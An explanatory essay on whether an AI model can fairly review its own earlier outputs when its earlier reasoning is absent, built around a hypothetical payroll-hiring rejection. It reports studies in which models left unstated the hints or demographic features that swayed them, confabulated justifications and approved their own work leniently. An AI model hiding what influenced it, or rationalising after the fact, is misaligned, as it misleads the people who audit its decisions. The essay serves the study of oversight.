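# Self-review by the same model: can a model fairly audit its own earlier outputs without seeing its earlier reasoning?

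## What self-review is and what the reviewing pass can see

In self-review, an AI model judges an output that it produced earlier. Developers ask a coding model to approve its own changes to a program, and organisations ask a language model to confirm that a score or decision it gave was sound. The later run, called the reviewing pass, often has only the finished answer, code or written justification, without the step-by-step text that the model wrote before it. Four separate problems can prevent a fair audit. The output may lack the information that the audit needs, the model may be lenient towards its own work, the reviewing pass may make the same mistakes as the original run, and models may be weak at finding errors, whoever made them.

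In a hypothetical case, a company uses a language model to screen applications for a payroll manager's post. The model reads one application, writes two pages of working and rejects the applicant. The company keeps only one paragraph of reasons: the applicant has three years of management experience where the advertisement asked for five, has never used the company's payroll software, and sent a covering letter that does not mention the post. Every statement in the paragraph is true. Four months later the applicant complains. A compliance officer pastes the application and the paragraph into a new conversation with the same model and asks whether the rejection was fair, and the model answers that it was.

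### Weights, context and turns

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it turns input text into output text. "The same model" means the same weights. Answering a question does not change the weights, so rejecting the payroll applicant left no trace in them. Any information the model can use about that case must come from its context. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, defines the context in *Context windows* as all the text a model can reference when it generates a response, including the response itself. It contrasts the context with the training data and likens it to a working memory.

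Unlike a person's working memory, the context starts empty with every request. OpenAI describes each text generation request as "independent and stateless". A chat has continuity because the software resends the earlier messages, or fetches a stored copy, each time the user writes. A turn is one user message and the model's complete reply, and a session is a series of turns with a common history. The compliance officer opened a new session, which contains none of the history in which the model wrote the rejection.

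The two pages of working are the model's earlier reasoning, or chain of thought, which can be much longer than the answer. In an example from OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, the model o4-mini was asked for a joke and generated 148 tokens (words or pieces of words). Of these, 128 were reasoning and did not appear in the message to the user.

### Two meanings of "fair"

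The officer's question mixes two meanings of "fair". A reviewer is fair if it holds this rejection to the same standard it would apply to anyone else's, while a decision is fairly reached if the model based it only on legitimate considerations.

A reviewer's impartiality doesn't guarantee its accuracy, or the reverse. Suppose that a career break after the birth of a child tipped the model towards rejecting an applicant, but the model's written explanation listed three other shortcomings instead. An impartial reviewer might still approve the explanation, because it could read the same whether or not the break had played a part. A reviewer that approved all its own work would be right about every sound decision, despite its bias. Evidence that a model judges its own work impartially therefore doesn't settle whether the career break affected the decision.

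A company with a blameless process might have rejected the application because the applicant was two years short of the advertised experience. But the complaint is still justified if the model let through other applicants with three years' experience and no career break. The officer can't tell from the fresh session whether it did, because the session doesn't include the other applications.

### Four things that vary

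Reviews differ in four respects, and a change in one of them need not bring a change in the others.

| What varies | Possible settings | In the hiring case |
|---|---|---|
| Who reviews | The same model or a different one | The model that rejected the applicant |
| What the reviewer sees | The output alone, the output with the conversation that led to it, or the earlier reasoning as well | The application and the paragraph, without the original instructions or the reasoning |
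| How the output appears | As the reviewer's own earlier message, or as text from the user | As text that the officer pasted in |
| What the reviewer must certify | Anything from "the paragraph contains no false statement" to "these were the real reasons" | That the rejection was fair |

Each setting affects a different obstacle. If the officer used another company's model, it might not repeat the first one's mistakes, but it would have the same paragraph to work from. If she could restore the two pages of working, the reviewer would have more information but might be as lenient as before.

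The third row concerns how messages are labeled. Software that sends messages to a model labels each one in the history as coming from the user or from the assistant, meaning the model. The officer's paragraph could go under either label. A developer can also put a different model's text under the assistant label, so showing the reviewer an output as its own earlier message (own-turn presentation) doesn't mean the reviewer wrote it. Experiments can test whether the label changes the verdict.

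In the last row, the officer could have asked several narrower questions, which need different evidence. To check whether the paragraph matches the application, a reviewer needs only those two documents. To check whether it applies the advertised criteria, the reviewer also needs the advertisement. To check whether the model treated similar applicants alike, the reviewer needs the other files. To check whether the stated reasons produced the rejection, the reviewer needs a record of the original run, or new runs of the screening in which somebody changes one detail, such as the career break, and looks for a change in the result.

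### When the earlier reasoning is really missing

A model can sometimes see its reasoning from earlier turns, though for a time this was rare. In October 2025, Anthropic told developers in *Understanding the context window* that its system automatically removed earlier thinking from the history, which left more room for the conversation. OpenAI took the same approach with o3 and o4-mini, and explained that it had trained the models to give their best output in ordinary conversations without the old reasoning. As late as June 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models* described a conversation in which the visible text carried over from step to step but the reasoning did not.

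The defaults have since changed. Anthropic's *Extended thinking* stated in September 2026 that Claude Opus 4.5 and models numbered 4.6 and higher keep the thinking from earlier turns in context, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and earlier models remove it. Anthropic's fuller list in *Thinking*, from November 2026, adds the Fable and Mythos models and Claude Haiku 5.5 to those that keep it. OpenAI made a similar change with the GPT-5.6 family, which by default gives the model its available reasoning from earlier turns, whereas older models get only the reasoning of the current turn. GPT-6.1 Sol also supports using reasoning from earlier turns. Developers can choose the behaviour on supported models, and OpenAI reports the mode that applied in a field of each response. An auditor can check that field to learn what the reviewing pass had in its context, which is safer than relying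 on a general statement about "the model".

If the officer had asked her question in the original conversation, whether the two pages of working were in context would have depended on the product. With GPT-5.6 or a recent Claude model on default settings, they normally would have been.

Even the older models keep their reasoning within a turn. Anthropic counts everything a model does before it completes its reply as one turn, including any tool calls, such as opening a file or running a program. Developers must send the thinking back with each tool result so that the model can continue from where it left off. OpenAI recommends the same, and found that including the reasoning improved results by about 3% on SWE-bench, a test in which models repair real software. A coding model that writes a change, runs the tests and checks its work before replying therefore still has its reasoning during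 the check. If a user asks for the check in the next message, an older model will usually have lost that reasoning.

#### Ways to lose reasoning that the product would keep

Even when a product preserves a model's reasoning by default, some changes to the conversation remove it. OpenAI removes the reasoning when a developer switches to another model family, moves to a less capable model in the same family, or continues the conversation from another organisation. From GPT-6.2 onwards, it also does so when somebody edits the history that came before the reasoning. Anthropic has comparable rules. On its own platform, Claude Fable 5.1 can read the thinking of Claude Opus 5.5, but not vice versa. In these products, the choice of reviewer therefore affects what the reviewer can see, although the two choices are separate in principle. A company that wants a cheaper model to audit a stronger one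 will often lose the reasoning, but it can keep the reasoning when the stronger model audits the cheaper one.

These restrictions exist to prevent distillation, in which someone trains a new model on an existing model's reasoning without permission, but they also affect honest auditors. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, only the account that created the thinking, or a linked account, can use it on Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. If an outside auditor received the complete transcript of the payroll screening and submitted it from her own account, Anthropic's system would drop the thinking and process the request without an error, and the model would judge only the visible text.

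#### Reviews that never had it

In other common arrangements the default makes no difference. In a fresh session, for example, the context holds only the two documents the officer pastes in. The passage of time alone does not have this effect, because OpenAI lets developers store a conversation and resume it in another session or on another device. OpenAI deletes individual responses after 30 days by default, but that limit does not apply to responses attached to a stored conversation. The officer might still have been able to reopen the original exchange four months later if the company had stored it and had not moved to a different family of models.

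Long sessions can also lose reasoning through compaction, in which the software may replace the older part of a conversation with something shorter as it approaches the context limit. Anthropic's *Compaction* describes a service in which the model writes a summary and later requests continue from it, with everything before it gone. Developers can also write the summary into a new first message themselves. Anthropic recommends this simple form and notes that no earlier thinking remains afterwards. xAI's *Context Compaction* describes a compressed item that does preserve prior reasoning, along with attached files and a record of the turns, but that the developer cannot read. A reviewer working from such an item has some version of the reasoning, but a passing remark about a career break might not survive the compression, and an auditor has no direct way to check.

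Saved documents are probably the most common case. A rejection in a personnel file or a change in a code repository contains only the finished output unless somebody also stored the reasoning. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic releases the raw reasoning of its commercial models. Both offer summaries, but OpenAI supplies them only on request, and Anthropic leaves them out by default on its newer models. A separate model writes Anthropic's summaries. A company that accepts the defaults has at most an encrypted block that it can send back to the model but cannot read. A company that runs a model on its own machines can log the full reasoning.

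The reviewing pass may therefore have evidence that the officer does not. In the original conversation, the model might have its two pages of working in context and answer that the rejection was fair, but the officer could not check that answer against the pages. Asking the model to copy them out may not help, since Anthropic warns that several recent Claude models may refuse requests to reproduce their internal reasoning in a reply.

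### Two measures of a reviewer

Experiments on review usually start with outputs whose quality the researchers already know, often because they planted the faults themselves. Two measures of the reviewer's performance are useful.

The first is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that the reviewer scores a randomly chosen good item above a randomly chosen bad one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. Suppose a reviewer scores five rejections for fairness from 0 to 10. The three fairly reached ones get 8, 7 and 5, and the two unfair ones get 6 and 3. The fair rejection scores higher in five of the six possible fair-unfair pairs (the exception is 5 against 6), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

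The second measure is the rate of false approvals, the share of bad items that the reviewer passes. If 20 of 200 rejections were unfair and the reviewer approves 15 of those 20, the rate is 75%. Overall accuracy can hide a high rate, because a reviewer that also approved all 180 fair rejections would be right in 185 of 200 cases, or 92.5%.

Leniency can raise the false approval rate without changing the AUROC. Suppose the reviewer of the five rejections approves anything with a score of 5 or more. It approves one of the two unfair rejections, so its false approval rate is 50%. If it adds two points to every score, the ranking and the AUROC stay the same. But the unfair rejections now have scores of 8 and 5, so it approves both and the false approval rate rises to 100%.

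## What a finished output can show about how it was reached

Both measures of a reviewer assume that unfair rejections differ from fair ones in some way that the reviewer can detect. When the compliance officer gives the model only the application and the paragraph of reasons, there may be no such difference. The argument has four steps:

1. Whether the model reached the rejection fairly depends on what it would have decided if an irrelevant feature of the application, such as the applicant's name, had been different.
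2. The model can write the same tidy paragraph after a fair process as after one that the name swayed.
3. The reviewer sees only that paragraph and the application.
4. The reviewer's approval is therefore weak evidence that the model reached the rejection fairly.

Nobody would dispute what the reviewer sees in a fresh session, but fairness must be defined carefully, and the claim about tidy paragraphs must be tested with experiments.

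### Fairness as a claim about a case that never occurred

A decision is fair towards a person, by the definition that Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) gave in *Counterfactual Fairness*, if it is the same in the actual world and in a world where that person belonged to a different demographic group. Their formal version is:

P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

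A is the protected attribute, such as sex or race; a is the person's actual value, and a′ is any other value. X stands for the person's other recorded features, U for background factors that nobody recorded, and Ŷ for the decision. The left side is the probability of decision y for the person as they are, and the right side is the probability of the same decision if their attribute had been a′. The two must be equal for every possible decision and every value of the attribute.

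To calculate the right side, an analyst first infers the background factors from what is known about the person, then sets the attribute to its new value, and finally works out how the other features and the decision would have changed. The last step matters because an attribute can affect a decision through other features. Kusner and colleagues imagine an insurer that charges more for red cars because aggressive drivers tend to prefer them. Members of one race also buy more red cars, although they drive no more aggressively and have no more accidents. The insurer does not use race, yet a customer of that race would on average have paid less had they belonged to another.

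The career break in the payroll case could work the same way. If the applicant had been a man, he might never have taken a break after the birth of a child. Swapping the name and pronouns but leaving the break in place is therefore a narrower test, and a model that penalised career breaks but ignored names would pass it. *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)* (2025) makes a related point about a loan applicant, which is that if an analyst changes the applicant's gender and ignores its connections to other features, counterfactual fairness becomes indistinguishable from the older idea of individual fairness, which requires similar decisions for similar people.

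*The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) criticizes this definition, pointing out that anyone who applies it must first choose which alternative worlds to consider and how to judge their closeness to the actual one. Two auditors could disagree, for example, about whether the male version of the applicant has a career break. Whichever version they choose, the answer depends on what the model would have decided about him, but the paragraph of reasons describes only the decision the model made.

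### What an approval is worth

Suppose the company's model has rejected 1,000 applicants but would have accepted 200 of them if the same application had carried a different name. A reviewer approves 760 (95%) of the 800 fair rejections and 180 (90%) of the 200 swayed by the name. The swayed rejections make up 19.1% of the 940 approved, compared with 20% of all 1,000 before the review.

| Reviewer | Fair rejections approved | Swayed rejections approved | Chance of sway after approval |
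|---|---|---|---|
| Approves 90% of swayed rejections | 760 of 800 | 180 of 200 | 180/940 = 19.1% |
| Approves 40% of swayed rejections | 760 of 800 | 80 of 200 | 80/840 = 9.5% |

The calculation is an application of Bayes' theorem, which is simplest in terms of odds:

odds of sway after approval = odds before × (approval rate for swayed rejections ÷ approval rate for fair ones)

The odds of sway before the review are 200 to 800, or 0.25. Approval by the lenient reviewer multiplies them by 0.90/0.95, which is almost 1, so they barely change. Approval by the stricter reviewer multiplies them by 0.40/0.95, or about 0.42. To bring the chance of sway down to 1%, a reviewer that approved 95% of fair rejections could approve only about 4% of swayed ones.

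A more capable model won't necessarily have a better ratio. If the paragraphs and applications in the swayed group are like those in the fair group, any reviewer that reads nothing else will approve both groups at the same rate. The ratio is then 1, and the approval has no value as evidence. An officer who knew that the model was harsh towards certain names could use the name on the application to adjust her estimate, but she would have learned about that harshness from other cases.

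A refusal can be more informative than an approval. The lenient reviewer refuses 40 fair rejections and 20 swayed ones, so a rejection it refuses has a one in three chance of having been swayed. For the stricter reviewer, 120 of the 160 refused rejections were swayed, or three in four.

### Evidence from altered applications

Researchers can find out what a model would have decided by running it again on an altered application. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated this procedure in *Biases in the Blind Spot* to look for unstated factors, which change a model's answer but do not appear in its justification. They call these factors "unverbalized biases" and use "bias" for any systematic shift in decisions, whether or not it is improper.

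They tested seven models on three tasks. In the hiring task, the model read a résumé and a job description and decided whether to interview the candidate (1,336 inputs). In the other two, it approved or rejected synthetic applications for loans (2,500 inputs) and for university (1,500 inputs). The models were Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4.1 Fast, GPT-4.1, QwQ-32B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two sizes of Gemma 3.

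#### How the method works

To choose which factors to test, the researchers sorted each task's inputs into 10 groups of similar texts and took three from each group. OpenAI's model o3 read these 30 inputs, without seeing any decisions, and proposed features that a biased evaluator might act on. For each feature, it also wrote one edit to strengthen it, one to weaken it, and a short guide to spotting mentions of it.

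GPT-4.1-mini then used the edits to write two versions of each application. For gender, some edits swapped pronouns, some changed a first name from Neil to Neila, and some added an explicit marker such as "male Director". A separate model checked whether the edits had changed anything besides the intended feature, and this check removed 42% of the candidate features.

Each model decided on both versions. The researchers counted only the pairs in which the decision flipped, because a pair with the same decision twice is no evidence that the feature had an effect. If the feature made no difference, random variation would produce about as many flips in each direction. They used McNemar's test to check whether the imbalance was too large to be explained by chance. Since they typically tested 30 to 190 features per model, some would have passed by luck at the usual 5% level, so they divided that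 level by the number of features. They started with 20 applications per group and doubled the number at each stage, dropping features that had become very unlikely to reach significance and stopping early on those with strong evidence. This cut the cost by about a third.

In the last check, GPT-5-mini read the models' step-by-step reasoning and judged whether they had cited the feature as a reason for their decision. Dismissing the feature as irrelevant counted as citing it, but copying a detail from the application did not. The researchers discarded a feature if the models cited it in more than 30% of either their responses to the original applications or the responses where the decision had flipped. Two people labelled 100 samples to validate this step, and GPT-5-mini agreed with their consensus 84% of the time. Its errors were mostly cases where it found a citation and the people did not.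 Such errors would hide real unstated factors more often than they would create false ones.

#### What they found

The effect size is the percentage-point difference in approval rates between the two versions. All the effects of gender, race and religion favoured women or minority applicants.

| Task | Unstated factor | Models affected | Effect size (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Female gender | 5 of 7 | 2.8 to 5.1 |
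| Hiring | Black identity or Black-sounding name | 5 of 7 | 2.7 to 5.1 |
| Hiring | Spanish language ability | 1 of 7 | 4.0 |
| Loans | Female gender | 5 of 7 | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Loans | Minority race or ethnicity | 2 of 7 | 2.0 to 6.0 |
| Loans | Minority religion | 1 of 7 | 3.7 |
| Loans | Good English | 3 of 7 | 2.1 to 4.8 |
| Loans | Formal tone | 2 of 7 | 3.3 to 4.4 |
| Admissions | Female gender | 3 of 7 | 2.6 to 6.0 |
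| Admissions | Minority race or ethnicity | 4 of 7 | 2.6 to 5.8 |

Arcuschin and colleagues report 52 such biases, with an average effect of 3.4 points. The count overstates their variety because it includes several versions of the same factor, such as six forms of gender in the hiring task. Only 35 of the 52 have a 95% confidence interval that excludes zero, even though all of them passed a stricter significance test. This is probably because the intervals come from a method designed for two separate groups, while McNemar's test uses the pairing in the data. To check the whole procedure, the researchers secretly instructed Gemma 3 27B to favour or disfavour certain features, and the procedure detected 85% of these planted biases.

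The paired responses show how a justification can change to fit the decision. In one pair, Claude Sonnet 4 assessed a motorcycle loan application from Andre Thompson, a janitor with a stated income of $156,564 and a credit score of 567. When the application described him as Caucasian, the model called the income "exceptionally high for a janitor", suspected fraud and rejected him. When it described him as African American, the model called the same income a "strong income level" and approved the loan. In another pair, Gemini 2.5 Flash assessed a university application and called Christopher Taylor's SAT score of 1130 a "significant hurdle". When the applicant was Christina Taylor, with the same record, the model suggested that the score might not fully reflect her academic potential.

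A reviewer who saw only Thompson's rejection would have good reason to accept it, because that income is odd for a janitor. The rejection looks more carefully reasoned than the approval.

These pairs don't prove that ethnicity or gender decided the individual cases. The researchers ran the models with some randomness, and decisions flipped in 5% to 20% of pairs, so chance must have caused many of the flips. For this reason, *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns against treating a single run as definitive evidence about an explanation. A feature's influence shows up in rates over hundreds of applications. Even an auditor with both of Thompson's applications could not be sure what caused the difference.

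Arcuschin and colleagues checked whether the models cited a factor, but did not ask reviewers to tell swayed decisions from fair ones, so the study does not show whether reviewers could. Paragraphs that never mention a name might still differ in subtler ways, such as how harsh they are about a small weakness. A reviewer who could recognise such signs would do better than the lenient reviewer in the calculation.

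The effects are also much smaller than the 20% in the payroll example. If the name swayed 3% of rejections, approval by a reviewer with the same approval rates of 95% and 90% would lower the chance of sway only from 3% to 2.8%. The reviewer's approvals would be right about 97% of the time, but almost entirely because sway was already rare. The seven models date from late 2024 to late 2025, so the effects may differ in size in newer models.

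### Answers that leave out a planted cause

In other experiments, researchers plant the cause themselves, so they know what to look for in the answer. Young (2026) gives a short history of this work in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that biasing features in a prompt could influence language models even when their step-by-step explanations didn't mention those features. In 2025, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, by Chen and colleagues, applied the idea to models trained to reason at length before answering. Chen and colleagues added hints to questions and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 often failed to mention the hints that had influenced them. For some types of hint, the models disclosed the influence as little as 25% of the time.

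Those results concern the reasoning text. A finished output can lose further information, because the model writes it afterwards and may not carry everything over. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Long-to-Short a Free Lunch?*, compared the two texts in eight small open models from the DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 families. They changed the setting of a question (for example, by presenting it as multiple choice) or added a misleading cue, and examined the cases in which the model's answer changed. They looked for three kinds of mismatch:

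- **Self-disagreement:** the model reaches one answer in its reasoning and gives another in its output.
- **Post-hoc rationalisation:** the answers match, but the explanation in the output does not match the reasoning. A model might admit in its reasoning that it is guessing and then present a confident derivation.
- **Withholding:** the model never mentions the cue that changed its answer, in either text.

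The two smallest models, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B and Qwen3-0.6B, disagreed with themselves in more than 30% of these cases. Post-hoc rationalisation was widespread in all eight models. When the researchers told Qwen3-8B to keep its response within a length limit, the reasoning shrank from 78% of the response to 33%, and withholding became more common. These are weak models, and the rates apply only to answers that had already proved unstable, so they are little guide to how often a current commercial model does the same. The results do show that the mismatches can be invisible in the output, because a model that disagrees with itself still gives a single answer and one that rationalises still gives a coherent explanation.

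Young's own study is much larger. He gave 12 open-weight reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions with misleading hints, such as a professor's opinion or an answer key from an unauthorised source. In 10,506 cases, a model chose the wrong answer the hint suggested. He then searched the reasoning and the visible answer for keywords related to the hint.

| Where the hint appears | Share of cases |
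|---|---|
| Reasoning and visible answer | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Visible answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

About two thirds of the visible answers therefore had no trace of the hint that had misled the model. GPT-OSS-120B did not mention a hint in any of its 819 visible answers, while DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3.5-27B usually mentioned the hint in their answers when they had mentioned it in their reasoning. Keyword searches miss paraphrases, and Young cautions that such measurements can vary considerably with the detection method.

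A more serious limitation for the payroll case is that the visible answer was often a single letter. An answer of "C" omits the cause, but it gives no other reason either, so it is hardly a misleading justification. The closer parallel is what Young calls confabulated justification, though he doesn't give a rate for it. In one example, DeepSeek-R1 had to choose the true statement about diabetic patients with urinary catheters. Its reasoning supported option B, but the hint pointed to option D. In its visible answer, the model chose D and explained that diabetic patients produce more dilute urine, which leaves fewer minerals to form deposits on the catheter. This explanation appeared nowhere in its reasoning.

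Bias can also affect a model's reasoning differently from its output. Rajwal, Garg and colleagues, in *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?*, measured 11 kinds of bias in five models and found a correlation of less than 0.6 between the bias in a model's thinking steps and the bias in its output, so neither is a dependable guide to bias in the other.

The experiments support a moderate version of the claim about tidy paragraphs. Models often leave out a factor that influenced them, and sometimes give a plausible reason in its place. The experiments don't show that justifications for swayed judgments are impossible to tell apart from justifications for fair ones.

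### Outputs that can be checked on their own

It seems that some outputs can be checked without seeing the reasoning behind them. Mathematicians accept a proof without knowing how its author found it, and a developer can test a program without reading the reasoning of the model that wrote it. Even if a model reached a proof by following a professor's hint, a reviewer can still check whether each line follows from the earlier ones.

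This objection is correct, but it concerns a different kind of claim. Whether a proof is valid depends only on the proof, so the first step of the argument does not apply to it. The same is true of many errors in Young's experiment. The hints pointed to wrong answers, so a reviewer who knew the subject could have marked those answers wrong without knowing about the hints. A reviewer may still miss such an error, but finding it does not require more information about the original run.

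Tests of a program establish less than proofs do. They show only how the program behaves on the inputs tried, so a reviewer may need to read the code to find other faults. Even a flawless program doesn't fully show how the model arrived at it. The model may have chosen one supplier's software library over another's because it compared their performance or because it followed an advertisement in a document it had read, and the code would run equally well either way.

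Hiring decisions rarely come with a proof. The officer can verify that the payroll applicant has three years of experience and that the advertisement asked for five, but those facts don't determine how much the shortfall should count against the applicant. An irrelevant feature can affect the decision by changing that weight, even when the facts are correct, as Thompson's income and Taylor's SAT score were in both versions of their applications.

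A strict rule would leave less room for this. If the company's rule was to reject everyone without a legally required certificate, and the applicant had none, the reviewer could confirm that the rejection was correct. It still could not tell from one file whether the model had waived the rule for other people.

### Outputs that give the cause away

Some outputs do reveal what influenced them. When the hint in Young's study was a professor's opinion, 58.8% of the misled models' responses acknowledged it in both the reasoning and the visible answer. One of DeepSeek-R1's answers included an explicit statement that the professor's emphasis on option D overrode an inconsistency the model had detected.

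Such disclosures make a review somewhat more useful. Suppose, for illustration, that swayed rejections in the payroll case mentioned the name 32.9% of the time, the rate at which visible answers in Young's study mentioned the hint. A reviewer that refused every swayed rejection that mentioned the name, approved the other swayed ones, and still approved 95% of the fair ones would approve 134 of the 200 swayed rejections. The chance that an approved rejection was swayed would fall from 20% to 15%. Disclosures would not help this reviewer with a model like GPT-OSS-120B, which never mentioned the hints in its answers.

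Mentioning a detail doesn't prove that it influenced the decision either. Arcuschin and colleagues found that Grok 4.1 Fast discussed demographic details far more openly than the other models. It brought up one race-related feature in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. In university admissions, it sometimes cited an applicant's background as an advantage that "adds diversity value". In loan decisions, it noted such details and called them irrelevant. A reviewer could object to the admissions response from the text alone, because the model gave the applicant's background as a reason. The loan response is harder to judge, because the disclaimer could be accurate or the detail could have affected the decision anyway.

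A disclosed reason is therefore stronger evidence than a missing one. If the model's paragraph had listed the career break among its reasons, the officer would have had strong grounds to reopen the case. Its absence should reassure her only to the extent that this model usually discloses such reasons, and she cannot learn that from one paragraph.

### Explanations that help predict behaviour

A third objection is that a model's explanation may help people predict what the model will do in similar cases, even if the explanation omits some causes. An explanation that does this must contain some information about how the model decides, which a reviewer could use.

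Hong and Roth (2026) tested this in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* Their 28 human participants saw a yes/no question and GPT-4's answer, then predicted its answer to a related question. They then saw GPT-4's explanation and predicted again. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 14 more correct predictions out of 700. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, although a second look at the same question may account for part of that. The explanations helped most when the related question included extra context (a gain of six percentage points) and slightly reduced accuracy for one set of questions that GPT-3.5 had written.

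Hong and Roth also used language models as judges, and the explanations helped these judges more than they helped the human participants. A weaker judge's accuracy rose by about 30 points on average and a stronger judge's by about 15. The stronger judge had less room to improve because it already predicted better without the explanations. Some human participants did well when an explanation stated a criterion that also applied to the new question. Others abandoned a correct prediction because of a persuasive but irrelevant detail. Hong and Roth do not claim that the explanations are faithful, meaning that they describe what produced the answer.

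A larger experiment supports the objection more strongly. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases. Most pairs came from real records about subjects such as heart disease, staff turnover and income, and the two cases differed in at most two features. Five other models predicted the tested model's answer to the second case, with and without seeing that model's explanation of its first answer.

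The researchers measured the improvement as a share of what was possible:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 79%, for example, it closes 9 of the 30 missing points, a gain of 30%. The actual gains for the 18 models ranged from 11% to 37%. In the income task, changing a person's education or occupation made a misleading explanation more likely, but changing their sex, race or age did not. This suggests that many omissions occur because a complicated judgement is hard to describe, rather than because of an attempt to hide a social bias. But mentioning sex is not very sensitive when predicting incomes from census data, and a model's explanations may omit it more often when the model screens job applicants.

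Mayne and colleagues tested whether a model's explanation contains anything that only that model could supply by replacing it with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The original explanations were only slightly better. For the GPT-5 family, the predictive gain was 35.9% with the model's own explanations and 31.7% with the substitutes, and for the other families the difference was between 1.7 and 3.0 points. A model that had not made the decision could therefore supply roughly nine tenths of the predictive value. The explanations were useful mostly because they gave a sensible account of why somebody might give that answer, and a swayed model can write such an account as easily as a fair one.

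Between 5% and 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue straight ahead and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, on the principle of not intervening when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve and kill the men. A reviewer who saw only the first answer would have found that it applied a recognisable moral principle correctly.

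The objection is right that explanations carry some information. They improve predictions on average, so the paragraphs from swayed and fair processes probably do differ a little. The officer could use the paragraph to predict that the model would also reject a man with three years' experience, but she would learn nothing about fairness from that prediction until somebody ran that application and compared the results.

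### Claims that an output-only review can support

A reviewer has the evidence it needs to check claims whose truth depends only on the finished output and the documents supplied with it, though its verdict may still be wrong. The officer's reviewer can confirm that the payroll applicant has three years of experience, has never used the company's software and did not mention the post in the covering letter. If it also has the advertisement, it can judge whether those shortcomings would justify a rejection. A reviewer can likewise check a calculation, a proof or the quotations in a summary.

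The reviewer can also find some faults in how the model reached the decision. A paragraph that gives the career break as a reason is evidence of an improper consideration, whatever else it contains. A stated principle that contradicts the rejection is also evidence of one. These findings can justify a new decision, though the reviewer can't tell whether the model would have rejected the applicant anyway.

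The reviewer has very little evidence that the stated reasons were the real ones, or that nothing else affected the result. If the model is asked to explain itself in a later turn, that explanation also needs evidence. The officer could sign a statement that the paragraph is accurate and that its reasons would support a rejection under the advertised criteria. Before signing a statement that the applicant's name or career break made no difference, she would need to know how the model decides when those details change.

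## Whether the same model can recover reasoning it no longer sees

The officer might reply that she asked the model that rejected the applicant, not an outsider, and that whoever makes a decision often knows things about it that were never written down. A manager who has turned somebody down can usually say more about the decision than the rejection letter does.

Philosophers call this advantage privileged access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example that a person can notice their own hunger without observing their behaviour, while everyone else has to infer it. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) says that a model introspects if it learns about its internal states by a process more reliable than any that a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. The officer's model meets this definition only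 if it can give her more information about the rejection than a different model could after reading the same two documents.

If she asks the model why it rejected the applicant, it could arrive at an answer in three ways. It could remember, using something the original run left behind. It could reconstruct a likely reason from the application and the paragraph. Or it could predict how it would treat such an application now. All three could produce the same sentence about three years of experience. But any competent reader can reconstruct a reason, and a prediction describes the model's habits rather than this run, so the officer's reply only works if the model can remember.

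### What carries over between runs

The model's weights stay the same, so any general tendency, such as harshness towards career breaks, carries over, but the weights hold no record of the rejection. The text carries over if somebody puts it back into the context. Within a conversation, the software can also keep some of the model's internal calculations in the key-value cache.

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. In every layer the token has a long list of numbers, its activations, which represent the token and what the model has worked out about it so far. An operation called attention lets the token draw on earlier ones. From each token's activations, the layer calculates three more lists: a query (q), a key (k) and a value (v). It compares the current token's query with the keys of all the tokens so far, and takes more from the values of those that match well:

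information gathered at token t = Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ, where aᵢ = exp(qₜ·kᵢ/√d) ÷ Σⱼ exp(qₜ·kⱼ/√d)

Both sums run over tokens 1 to t, d is the length of a query, and the shares aᵢ add up to 1. A token's key and value don't depend on later tokens, so they stay the same as the conversation grows. The software stores them instead of recalculating them for every new token.

Activations can contain more information than the words they belong to. Those at a token near the end of the application might encode an early judgement of the applicant, which the model could use to answer a question later in the same conversation. The cache is therefore the only place outside the text where part of the original run could survive.

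But the weights and the preceding text determine every key and value in the cache, apart from tiny rounding differences, so the cache isn't an independent record. If the software deletes the cache, it can rebuild the same values by processing the same text again, but not if part of that text is missing.

If the company's software removes the two pages of working from the original conversation, the activations for the application stay the same, because the application came before the working. The keys and values for the working disappear. The paragraph's activations change because the model wrote it with the working in context, and the software now recalculates them as though the paragraph came straight after the application.

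| | Reasoning kept | Reasoning removed, same conversation | Fresh session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Same | Same | Same |
| Original instructions | Present | Present | Absent unless the officer pastes them in |
| Activations for the application | Original | Same as the original | Different, because different text comes first |
| Reasoning and its activations | Present | Absent | Absent |
| Activations for the paragraph | Original | Recalculated without the reasoning | Recalculated without the reasoning, after different text |

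The model can therefore repeat some of its first reaction. If the career break counted against the applicant as soon as the model read the application, it will probably count against them again on a second reading. Anything that appeared only in the model's written reasoning is lost, such as a doubt it raised and then dropped. The model would not normally write the same two pages if it started again, because the software chooses each token partly at random.

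The reasoning a model no longer sees can be much more informative than an explanation written after the answer. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, asked a judge to predict how three small models would answer questions about a passage. Reading a model's reasoning on a different question improved the judge's accuracy by 18.4 to 24.0 percentage points, while reading an explanation written after the answer improved it by 2.8 to 4.5 points.

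### Explanations requested after the answer

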